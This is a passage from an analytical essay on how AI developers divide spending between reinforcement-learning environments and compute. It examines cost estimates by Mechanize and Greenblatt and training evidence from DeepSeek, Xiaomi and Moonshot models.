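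Hand-built environments could be superseded in the same way. An engineer who writes 400 of them is putting human knowledge into a system, and a model may soon write 400,000. The mechanical edits in SWE-smith give this prediction some support. The program that made them used no information about the mistakes programmers tend to make, yet a model trained on its bugs improved about as much as one trained on bugs made by reversing real changes.

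Go also shows why the prediction may go too far. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games or human knowledge of how to play well, but people still gave it the rules and the way to decide who had won. Like the rules of Go, a test suite in a coding environment provides the definition of success that RL requires and leaves the model to work out how to succeed.

Most environments combine ideas about how to do a task with knowledge of what the customer wants. A grader that gives partial credit for loading the data reflects an engineer's opinion about how to do the job. Zeng and colleagues chose environments, such as sorting numbers by hand, that they believed would develop reasoning. Sutton's argument applies well to choices like these, and Guo and colleagues have already replaced one such choice, the schedule of difficulty, with a learned method. The argument applies less well to deciding what a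 customer wants and whether the grader measures it.

A developer could also try to automate the rules. Zhang and colleagues contrast environments written as programs, which are easier to control and verify, with simulators that learn from data how a world responds. Learned simulators can cover more situations, but they may respond in ways the real software never would. Dong and colleagues tested a model trained in such a simulator. It scored higher than a Qwen3 model of the same size without that training on τ²-Bench (31.8% versus 26.2%), but lower on a test of calling software functions (23.9% versus 40.4%). Dong and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

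Sutton's argument is also about the long run, and he accepted that human knowledge often helps at first. A company that wants a better spreadsheet agent next year can sensibly pay people to build its environments, even if models will build better ones two years later. The prospect of better replacements mainly affects how long the environments keep their value, and so how much the company should be willing to pay for them.

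## What a task costs and how much is worth spending on it

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated how much a developer should pay for a task, based on the compute it will use to train on that task. They concluded that paying much less than $500 was already inefficient, and that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars within about a year. Their company, Mechanize, sells expensive tasks and would profit if customers believed this, but they showed every step of the calculation, so readers can change the inputs.

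### How much compute one task uses

The calculation starts with the price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. Erdil and colleagues used the sale price because a processor that is busy with training can't serve paying customers, so the developer's cost of training is the revenue it gives up, or opportunity cost.

In Mechanize's experience, a rollout on an advanced task already averaged about 100,000 tokens, compared with about 20,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI had observed that rollouts were getting about five times longer each year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens by the following summer. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, the number they give for DeepSeek's R1, and five uses of each task across research and production runs:

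500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

The same steps with 100,000 tokens give $480 over the task's lifetime, which matches their figure of about $500 for 2025. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption | Cost per rollout | Rollouts in total | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
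| Mechanize's forecast | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Rollouts stay at 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Rollouts reach a million tokens | $15.00 | 320 | $4,800 |
| List price is three times the real cost | $2.50 | 320 | $800 |
| 16 rollouts per group instead of 64 | $7.50 | 80 | $600 |
| Ten passes through the tasks in every run | $7.50 | 3,200 | $24,000 |

The last row matters because Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize assume that each task gets only one group of rollouts per run. Khatri and colleagues used each of their mathematics problems about ten times, and Tan and colleagues found that 25 repetitions did little harm. A developer that reuses its tasks this heavily uses far more compute on each one than Mechanize estimated.

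The right price per token is harder to settle because the markup can change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers, so its prices barely exceeded its costs. A year later it earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion, so customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. At that markup, $2,400 of compute at list prices would cost the developer about $350.

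Even so, the list price may be the right measure of what compute costs a company in Anthropic's position. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it gives up sales whenever it uses its chips to train a model, however little it pays for them. A company with idle processors would give up almost no sales by training.

### Greenblatt's lower estimate

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considered how much AI companies could afford to spend on environments. He guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion on everything in 2025, and Anthropic about $6 billion. He thought a company might reasonably devote a twentieth of its spending to environments, which for OpenAI would be more than $1 billion.

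A billion dollars would buy ten million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. An hour of a decent software engineer's time costs roughly $100, but Greenblatt expected engineers to build similar environments in batches, so even a low average price could pay for a lot of work. A batch of 1,000 environments at $100 each, for example, has a budget of $100,000.

He also estimated that a long rollout on a hard software task might cost between $0.10 and $1 in compute, and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. He suggested spending within a factor of ten of that total on each environment.

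On the AI Alignment Forum, where the post also appeared, a commenter called jsd agreed with this reasoning and pointed Greenblatt to Mechanize's essay, which was new to him. Greenblatt agreed with the essay's direction but thought it overstated what the average environment would cost within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

jsd then looked for the source of the disagreement. Mechanize's 320 rollouts per task fell within Greenblatt's range, but its $7.50 per rollout was far above his maximum of $1. jsd didn't think 500,000 tokens was especially high, since rollouts on hard software tasks often run into the millions.

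Greenblatt replied that developers also train on many smaller tasks, which lowers the average, and that list prices could easily be three times what companies pay for compute. He conceded that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks. He expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. Dividing Mechanize's $2,400 by three and then by ten gives $80 per task.

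Greenblatt's reason for the last factor of ten was that companies can't effectively expand their spending on environments very fast, whereas an established industry can already sell them more compute. That factor has little to do with what a good task is worth. If he is right, spending on environments could catch up as the industry that supplies them matures.

### When expensive compute justifies expensive tasks

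Erdil and colleagues compare a $100 task that uses $2,400 of compute to cheap tires on a Ferrari, and the comparison has a sound basis. Suppose a developer can buy as many tasks as it likes at either $100 or $1,000. With $2,400 of compute added to each, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns more than 1.36 times as much from it. If each task used only $100 of compute, the totals would be $200 and $1,100, and the model would have to learn more than 5.5 times as much.

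When compute is expensive, an expensive task therefore needs to deliver less improvement to justify its price, but somebody still has to show that the extra $900 delivers it. A simple production function, a formula relating inputs to output, helps show how much a developer should spend. Let E be spending on tasks and environments, C spending on compute, and Q the resulting improvement in the model.

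If the two inputs are strict complements, the scarcer one limits the result:

Q = min(E/a, C/b)

Here a and b are the amounts of E and C that one unit of improvement requires. The best ratio of E to C is a/b, which can be any number, so even perfect complementarity is no reason to spend equal amounts on them. If a sound task costs $100 to make and the model needs $2,400 of compute to learn from it, a developer who spends $2,400 on the task wastes $2,300.

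A less extreme formula, called Cobb-Douglas, lets a developer make up for less of one input with more of the other:

Q = k × E^α × C^β

The constant k sets the scale. The exponents give the sensitivity to each input, so increasing E by 1% raises Q by about α%. One more dollar for tasks adds αQ/E, and one more dollar for compute adds βQ/C. A developer has found the best split when these are equal, because moving a dollar in either direction would then gain nothing. That happens when:

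E/C = α/β

The table shows what this implies for a developer with $2,500 to spend per task. The exponents are invented and add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the result. The last column compares the split that Mechanize warns against, $100 for the task and $2,400 for compute, with the best split.

| α (tasks) | β (compute) | Best spending on the task | Result of spending only $100 on it |
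|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $1,250 | 39% of the best |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | $500 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | $250 | 97% |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | $100 | 100% |

If tasks and compute matter equally, paying $100 for a task wastes more than 60% of the money, which is as wasteful as Mechanize claims. If compute matters nine times as much, the loss is 3%. The compute bill is about $2,400 in every row, so a developer can't decide what to pay for a task just from knowing that the compute bill is high.

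The formula does support one of Mechanize's predictions. The best ratio of task price to compute spending stays the same as budgets grow, so a developer who spends five times as much on compute for each task should also pay five times as much for the task. But paying a few thousand dollars for a task that uses $2,400 of compute means spending about as much on the task as on compute, or more, and Erdil and colleagues don't show that tasks matter that much. Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't supply the exponents either, because they counted mathematics problems and rollouts, not dollars.

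Neither formula accounts for compute that makes a model worse, as more training can when the grader is exploitable. A developer therefore has good reason to pay whatever it takes to ensure that a task is sound, but the benefit of spending more than that is much less certain.

### What developers pay for tasks and environments

The best public figures on prices come from interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. Several interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and that figure came up for especially complex software tasks. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

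Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, according to the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Overseas programmers build many of them, imitating sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost far more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task is much lower. Spread over 500 tasks, a $300,000 copy adds $600 to each, and a $20,000 website adds $40.

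The data used to build environments also costs money. Some coding environments are made from private software repositories, and Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying defunct startups just for their repositories. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that the data company Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on businesses' internal messages and documents. It pays between $100,000 and $2 million for one mid-sized company's data. Some of this data goes into simulations in which a model learns to pick up work already under way.

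Labor probably accounts for most of the price of a hand-built task. Mercor, one of the largest data suppliers, pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to figures obtained by The Information and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. Labelbox, another supplier, said that about 20% of its contractors earned more than $90 an hour, according to ForkLog. If two thirds of a typical task's price went to an expert earning $100 an hour, a $200 task would pay for little more than an hour of work and a $2,000 task for about 13 hours. That time has to cover writing the task, solving it and checking the grader.

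A higher price doesn't always mean a better task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of American suppliers that sell to Chinese developers, gives the same range and explains that buyers pay extra to keep rivals from getting the same training material. A developer could therefore pay either $500 or $2,500 for the same task.

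### How spending on environments compares with spending on compute

The usual comparison of spending on environments and compute uses figures from two different companies. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2026, a ratio of about one to 19. They acknowledge that Anthropic is the smaller company but still expect it to spend far more on compute than on environments.

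Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic spent the $1 billion it had discussed for environments evenly over the year, about $500 million of it fell in that half, which is at most about 8% of the $5.93 billion. But Anthropic may have spent more or less than it discussed.

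Anthropic's accounts for 2025 set a loose upper limit on its data spending. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The remaining $5.3 billion covered data, salaries, marketing and everything else, so Anthropic must have spent considerably less on data than on compute.

ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025. OpenAI's research compute for 2025 cost roughly half of Barber and Denain's $19 billion figure for 2026, so the planned spending was about a tenth of the 2025 compute cost.

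Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion, that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They divided the combined estimated revenue of the major data-labeling companies by the compute cost of the final training runs of six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This method inflates the ratio, because the revenue includes sales to customers who trained other models, while the compute cost leaves out experiments and abandoned runs.

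How the cost of data compares with the cost of compute depends heavily on which compute is counted. Zhu and Kang give the example of MiniMax, a Chinese company that trained its M1 model with RL on about 140,000 samples, using about $500,000 of compute. They assume that people would charge $100 to produce each sample, so the data would cost about $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. But according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute in the first nine months of 2025, about ten times the cost of the data.

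The final training run is too narrow a basis for dividing a budget between environments and compute, because it leaves out the experiments needed to produce a good model. Total research compute includes too much, since a large part of it goes to pretraining, which needs no environments. If RL took a quarter of OpenAI's projected $19 billion in research compute, a $1 billion environment budget would equal about 21% of RL compute spending, instead of 5% of the total. RL's share varies between companies. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

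Spending on data also includes some compute. Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But suppliers' revenue excludes some spending on data, because developers increasingly pay their own staff to build environments.

### Whether prices rose as Mechanize predicted

The deadline for Mechanize's prediction was around August 2026. Developers keep their prices confidential, and Barber and Denain's price range dates from about seven months earlier. At that time, $2,000 per task was at the top of the usual range, so some developers were already paying close to what Mechanize expected. But the middle of the range was several hundred dollars, which is closer to Greenblatt's view that Mechanize's estimate was too high by a factor of ten.

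The range also covers only tasks that developers buy. Kourabi and Patel expect leading developers to extract many coding tasks automatically from old bug fixes, as Badertdinov and colleagues did. DeepSeek got 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. The average cost per training task is therefore probably well below the average purchase price. Greenblatt mostly doubted that companies would pay Mechanize's prices for a typical environment, and found it more plausible that they would pay them for a few excellent ones.

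Some later developments point toward higher prices. ForkLog reported that top experts were expected to earn $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, and demand for their work has kept growing. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, with about 91% coming from AI model developers. But revenue can also grow because customers buy more tasks, even if the price of each task stays the same.

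Other developments should push prices down. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies partly so that competition will make some kinds of environments cheaper. The Information doubts that the startups have any lasting protection against competitors. ChinaTalk adds that a supplier can resell a finished environment at almost no cost, and has reason to do so quickly because environments lose value as models improve. Eventually, developers may be better off having a model such as GPT-6 Astra build the environments.

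The prediction that spending on data and compute would rise in proportion looks weaker. While Mercor's revenue grew by 70%, Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mercor's revenue is an imperfect measure of data spending, since other suppliers may have grown faster and developers now do more of the data work themselves.

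OpenAI also appears to plan faster growth in spending on compute than on environments. ForkLog reports a planned 2030 budget of $8 billion for experts and environments, eight times the 2025 figure, which implies growth of about 50% a year. Claw Times, a minor site relaying press reports on investor documents, reports that planned spending on research compute will rise from about $30 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, roughly doubling each year. The two plans may use different definitions, and the $30 billion conflicts with the $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite for the same year. Still, the figures would have to be far off for the two budgets to be growing at the same rate.

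The available evidence suggests that Mechanize was roughly right about the price of the best tasks but probably wrong about the price of typical tasks. Its warning about waste could still be correct, because developers may be paying too little for tasks.

### Why spending shares don't show what the next dollar buys

A developer that spends 19 times as much on compute as on environments may look as if it neglects environments, or as if it has learned that they matter little. The ratio doesn't support either reading. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the gain from one more dollar for tasks, divided by the gain from one more dollar for compute, is:

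(α/β) × (C/E)

When a developer spends 19 times as much on compute as on tasks (C/E = 19), whether the next dollar should go to tasks or compute depends entirely on the exponents. If the best ratio of compute to task spending is 4, the next dollar buys 4.75 times as much improvement when spent on tasks as when spent on compute. If the best ratio is 19, it buys the same improvement either way. If the best ratio is 49, it buys only about 0.4 times as much when spent on tasks. An outsider can't tell from the company's accounts which ratio is best.

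A developer that knew its returns on compute and environments would shift money toward whichever returned more until an extra dollar returned the same on either. The middle claim therefore implies that developers have misjudged their returns or that something prevents them from spending more on environments.

Maintaining quality while expanding production is a plausible obstacle. Barber and Denain's interviewees called it the main bottleneck, and one founder said it kept his company from earning more. If suppliers can't check more tasks properly, a developer that suddenly doubles its order will get worse tasks or pay much more for them. Additional tasks may then be a poor purchase even if the average task is an excellent one, and more money wouldn't necessarily fix a shortage of good environments quickly.

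At $2,000 per task, a set as large as DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks would cost about $49 million. The leading developers could afford many such sets, since that is a small sum for a company that spends billions on compute. If they still lack good environments, the price of a task is unlikely to be the main reason.

Annual spending figures also don't show how long each purchase lasts. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI buys website copies once, reuses them for later models, and feeds records of earlier attempts into other stages of training. Compute bought for a training run is used up when the run ends. A lab with a small yearly budget for environments can therefore build up a large collection, although some become too easy as models improve.

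The answer also depends on the time frame. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so an extra dollar this month may not get it more compute for training until next year, unless it diverts processors from serving customers. It can get new tasks much sooner. Over the next few months, a developer may be able to readily buy more environments but not more compute, even if compute would be the better investment over two years.

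## What the training of leading models shows

People on both sides also cite the models themselves, because company budgets don't show whether environments or compute contribute more. If a developer changed only one of the two, the next model's scores would show how much the change helped. The best-known cases are less clear because developers tend to change everything they can between models.

### OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4

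The usual example in favor of compute is o3. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for it as for o1, and o3 was much better at mathematics and programming. xAI made a similar leap from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

But the tasks changed too. OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to its GPT-4o model, and according to Patel and AJ, this helped most in fields with checkable answers. For o3, OpenAI used environments in which the model calls several tools during one attempt. The finished model could zoom in on a photograph, do some calculations and work out where it was taken, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. When xAI announced Grok 4, it said it had expanded its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and programming to many more fields.

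A simple formula shows why such cases can't separate the two factors:

gain = a × log₁₀(growth in RL compute) + b × log₁₀(growth in environments)

Suppose a developer increases both RL compute and environments tenfold, and a model's score rises by 30 points. Compute may have contributed 25 points and environments five, or the other way around. If both grow tenfold again for the next model and each adds as many points as before, the score rises by another 30 points and the split is still unknown. To work it out, an outsider would need a pair of models between which compute and environments grew at different rates, and would have to know both rates. In real training, the contributions are even harder to separate because algorithms improve at the same time and the value of compute depends on the tasks.

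### Progress on an older pretrained model

Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They conclude that post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) and more RL compute alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months. They give no source for the claim that these models share a pretrained model, but if they are right, a developer can stay near the frontier for well over a year without pretraining a larger one.

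The description "the same pretrained model" may not be quite accurate, though, because developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts more text, chosen to improve its knowledge of certain subjects or prepare it for RL. Meta used a trillion tokens for this in a recent programming model, and Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. For comparison, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used 15.5 trillion tokens to pretrain the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025). Some mid-training text consists of records of earlier RL attempts, so practice in environments can also improve the base model for the next round.

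In the same article, Kourabi and Patel also say the large volumes of data OpenAI buys played a key part in its post-training gains. The episode is therefore evidence for post-training as a whole, and both people who favor compute and people who favor environments can cite it.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. This is good evidence that total training compute doesn't determine how capable a model is, but it has the same limitation. OpenAI had moved its effort from pretraining to post-training, where RL compute, tasks and graders all grew. GPT-5 can also reason at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not do, so some of its advantage came from inference compute.

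Kourabi and Patel believe that Google still used little compute on post-training for Gemini 3 compared with other leading developers, and that it gained more than most from scaling up pretraining. Yet in a comparison DeepSeek published in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 on nearly every test for which both had scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 54.2% to GPT-5's 35.2%. GPT-5 was a few months older, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but investing heavily in RL was evidently not the only way to build a leading model.

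### DeepSeek's tasks and its comparison between them

DeepSeek publishes much more about training than OpenAI or Google. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Kourabi and Patel put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%.

V3.2 trained on about 85,000 agent tasks. More than half involved searching the web, and most of the others involved fixing software bugs. Another 5,908 were problems the model solved by writing and running code. The remaining 4,417, about 5% of the total, came from 1,827 synthetic environments.

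An AI agent built these environments from web data, much as in Agent-World, and made each task harder step by step. In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip under conditions that are hard to meet all at once but easy to check. The plan can't repeat any hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals and tickets on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel.

DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. If V3.2 made all 100 attempts at each task, the 4,417 tasks kept took about 440,000 attempts, not counting attempts at the rejected tasks. DeepSeek therefore used some of its compute to improve the environments.

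To test whether the synthetic environments helped, researchers at DeepSeek also took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had RL and trained it only in those environments. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and two other tests of tool use. An earlier model, V3.2-Exp, was trained with RL only on code and search, and DeepSeek reports that this did not improve its scores on the same tests. If so, the compute used for code and search did not help in this area, which supports the weak claim.

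However, DeepSeek gives no compute figures for the two runs, so they may not have used the same amount of compute. The model also uses purpose-built functions in both the synthetic environments and the tests, so those environments look more like the tests than code and search do. The result fits the weak transfer between environments that Xi and colleagues found with small models.

DeepSeek attributes its gains in reasoning to compute. It reports that performance improved consistently over several months as it extended the RL budget, and it expects further gains from extending it again. This doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because DeepSeek was also developing new tasks over the same period.

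It also trained a variant called Speciale only on reasoning tasks, with a weaker penalty for long answers and an additional set of mathematical proofs. The score on the HMMT mathematics competition rose from 92.5% to 99.2%, while the average answer grew from 19,000 to 27,000 tokens. The different tasks, the different scoring rule and the longer answers may all have contributed to the higher score.

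### What Xiaomi's RL cost

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives a price for RL. It covers two models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Pro uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters, and Flash uses 15 billion of its 310 billion.

| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, before RL | 58.4 | 48.7 |
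| Score after RL | 72.6 | 65.7 |

For $0.9 million, RL lifted the small model well above where the large one had started, which is a good return compared with the price of pretraining a larger model. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining Pro on Xiaomi's 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and $2 an hour per processor, this comes to about $10 million. RL would have cost about a quarter as much as pretraining for Pro and, by the same method, about 15% as much for Flash. The assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

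Xiaomi expanded its batches, added more varied environments and more harnesses, and used more compute for grading, all at the same time. The batches were very large, with 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per step. Xiaomi's graders compare the attempts in a group and favor the more accurate and efficient ones, rather than giving the same reward to every solution that passes the tests.

Grading took 12.7% of Pro's RL budget, or about $330,000. That would normally be counted as compute spending, but its purpose was to improve feedback, which is part of environment quality.

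The scores rose steadily during each run. If the task pool stayed the same throughout, more RL compute kept helping on a broad set of tasks, at least up to $2.6 million. The runs don't show how much less the models would have learned from narrower tasks or simpler grading. The cost also leaves out mid-training, in which Xiaomi trained the models on many records of agents at work so that the models would try more useful approaches during RL.

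The number of tokens per attempt, which bears on the price of tasks, averaged between 110,000 and 150,000. That is far fewer than the 500,000 Mechanize had forecast for advanced tasks by the summer of 2026, but Xiaomi's average also includes easier tasks.

### More compute for a similar kind of training

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists, each with RL in its own field, and then teaching a single model to imitate them all. This replaced the stage in which V3.2 was trained with RL on many kinds of task at once. One computing cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time, but many may hold copies of the same task, so the number of sandboxes doesn't measure how varied the tasks are.

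| Model | Tasks and environments | RL compute | What readers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 85,000 agent tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 synthetic environments | Over 10% of pretraining cost for all post-training | Two kinds of task, without matched compute |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once | RL for more than ten specialists | A small and a large model after similar training |
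| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,568 tasks per step in code, general, visual and cybersecurity work | $2.6 million, very roughly 25% of pretraining cost | Scores as RL spending grows |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | As for Pro | $0.9 million, very roughly 15% of pretraining cost | As for Pro |

None of the comparisons in the last column changes the environments while holding compute fixed. The two versions of V4 come closest to the reverse, a change in compute with similar tasks. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters at a time and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. DeepSeek pretrained both on a little over 30 trillion tokens, so Pro took nearly four times as much pretraining compute, and both went through the same kind of post-training. These are their scores when they reason for as long as possible:

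| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 73.2 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual knowledge) | 34.1 | 57.9 |

If Flash and the larger model were trained with RL on much the same tasks, the extra compute added a great deal of factual knowledge and about ten points each in web research and command-line work. It helped little with fixing software bugs, for which developers have thousands of environments, and hardly at all with mathematics, where Flash had little room left to improve. RL also takes more compute per token on a larger model, so the difference isn't due to pretraining alone.

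DeepSeek had already blamed V3.2's narrower knowledge on too little training compute and planned to scale up pretraining to fix this. Before any post-training, V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 28.3% for V3.2's base model. V4-Flash's much smaller base model also scored slightly higher than V3.2's, at 30.1%, so better data and design helped as well.

### A direct comparison of prices on a small model

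*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests something close to the middle claim, although on a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. It estimates the cost of adding environments, tasks or attempts, or of using a larger model. Generating an environment cost $4.10 and a task $0.18. A training run of 1,000 steps took about five hours of processor time.

At these prices, adding environments ranked first. It would lose that position only if an environment cost more than about $40, roughly 3.4 times the highest price the researchers measured ($11.80, for software engineering).

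Developers commonly pay far more than $40 for hand-built tasks and environments. At those prices, compute would be the better purchase if everything else stayed the same. But the $40 threshold assumes that each attempt at a task costs as little as it does for a tiny model. Mechanize estimates that a leading developer spends hundreds or thousands of dollars on compute for a single task, so it could pay much more for an environment before compute became the better purchase. The study supports the middle claim for small models and cheap, automatically generated environments, but its results can't be applied directly to a company that buys hand-built ones.

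### Whether good environments let developers with less compute keep up

If environments matter enough, a developer with less compute should be able to match rivals with more in fields where its environments are good. Front-end coding, or building the part of a website or application that people see and use, may be one such field. According to the blog post *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, introduced in July 2026, excels on third-party benchmarks in web development, other coding and complex agent tasks but does less well in plain-text chat.

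An RL environment can capture front-end work fairly well. In *WebCoder* (2026), a task may include screenshots to reproduce, written requirements and an existing program. The model edits the code, runs the application and inspects the result. A separate grader then builds and runs the finished application and bases the score only on what it finds, not on the model's description of its work.

K3's uneven strengths are what we would expect if Moonshot had especially good coding environments. But K3 is a poor example of success without much compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, while K2 had 1 trillion and used 32 billion. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that better design, training methods and data made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. If Moonshot used as many tokens as before, pretraining took 3.25 times as much compute as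 K2's. With the claimed efficiency gain, that would be equivalent to about eight times K2's compute.

K3 can also process images, which helps a model check whether a web page looks right. Moonshot introduced joint RL on text and images in an earlier model, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so part of K3's skill at web development may come from training that predates K3.

Moonshot's researchers don't attribute K3's success to RL alone. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, they argue that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had kept improving their RL methods while model size stayed near a trillion parameters. The researchers thought this approach would eventually reach a limit, so they scaled up both RL and model size.

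Even then, K3 did not quite catch up. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it scored 57.1 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed both overall.

Smaller companies can still do well in a narrow field. Kourabi and Patel say that Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, can train competitive models of their own because they have good data from users. Such companies save compute by starting from a model that somebody else has pretrained, so they are better evidence for specializing an existing model than for replacing compute with environments when building one.

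Developers with less compute can also buy environments. Kourabi and Patel believe purchased environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They think both companies buy from Surge, an American data supplier, but they offer no measurements. If leading developers can buy similar environments, the purchases would help a smaller rival keep pace more than overtake them.

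Distillation is a competing explanation. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers to problems, which gives it some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without most of the cost. DeepSeek's results suggest that this works well. After training on data written by DeepSeek's own specialist models, V3.2 was only marginally worse than those models, and further RL effectively closed the gap.

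For V4, DeepSeek trained the student on the probabilities that its teachers assigned to every possible next token. A rival usually can't get these from a commercial model, but it can get written answers, which were all that V3.2's method needed. DeepSeek was copying its own models, so this doesn't show that any company copied a competitor's. But because such copying is possible, a strong model from a developer with little compute isn't necessarily evidence of good environments.

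Epoch AI found that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. General progress in algorithms would not, by itself, let a developer with far less compute stay so close. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a follower four months behind would still need about 70% as much compute as the leader had used. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind.

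The actual lag is much shorter. Good environments could partly explain this, as could distillation and published research. Leading companies also spread their compute over many experiments and products, so they may not use ten times as much as their followers on any one model.

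## Whether better environments speed up progress overall

The strong claim is about the pace of the whole field, so we can check it against several years of test scores, even though it is hard to tell what improved any individual model. According to the 2025 post from Redwood Research, the claim's defenders say that the scale-ups so far were not a fair trial of RL, because companies couldn't find enough decent environments quickly, and that this shortage could soon ease.

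Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a more dramatic version, in which AI first automates its own software research and within months generates the data and learning environments for its successors. The article suggests a shortage of data could slow this cycle.

### Why the trend may already include better environments

Greenblatt replies in the Redwood Research post that a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances. Each advance seems to the people working on it like it should break the trend, but progress would slow down without a supply of them. He expects that better environments already produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. If so, further improvements would sustain the trend rather than push progress above it.

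Something similar may happen within a single training run. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, and two other researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that a model's pass rate on one task may leap from 0.5% to 90%, but that the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. On a 50-task test, a leap of that size on one task raises the average by less than two points.

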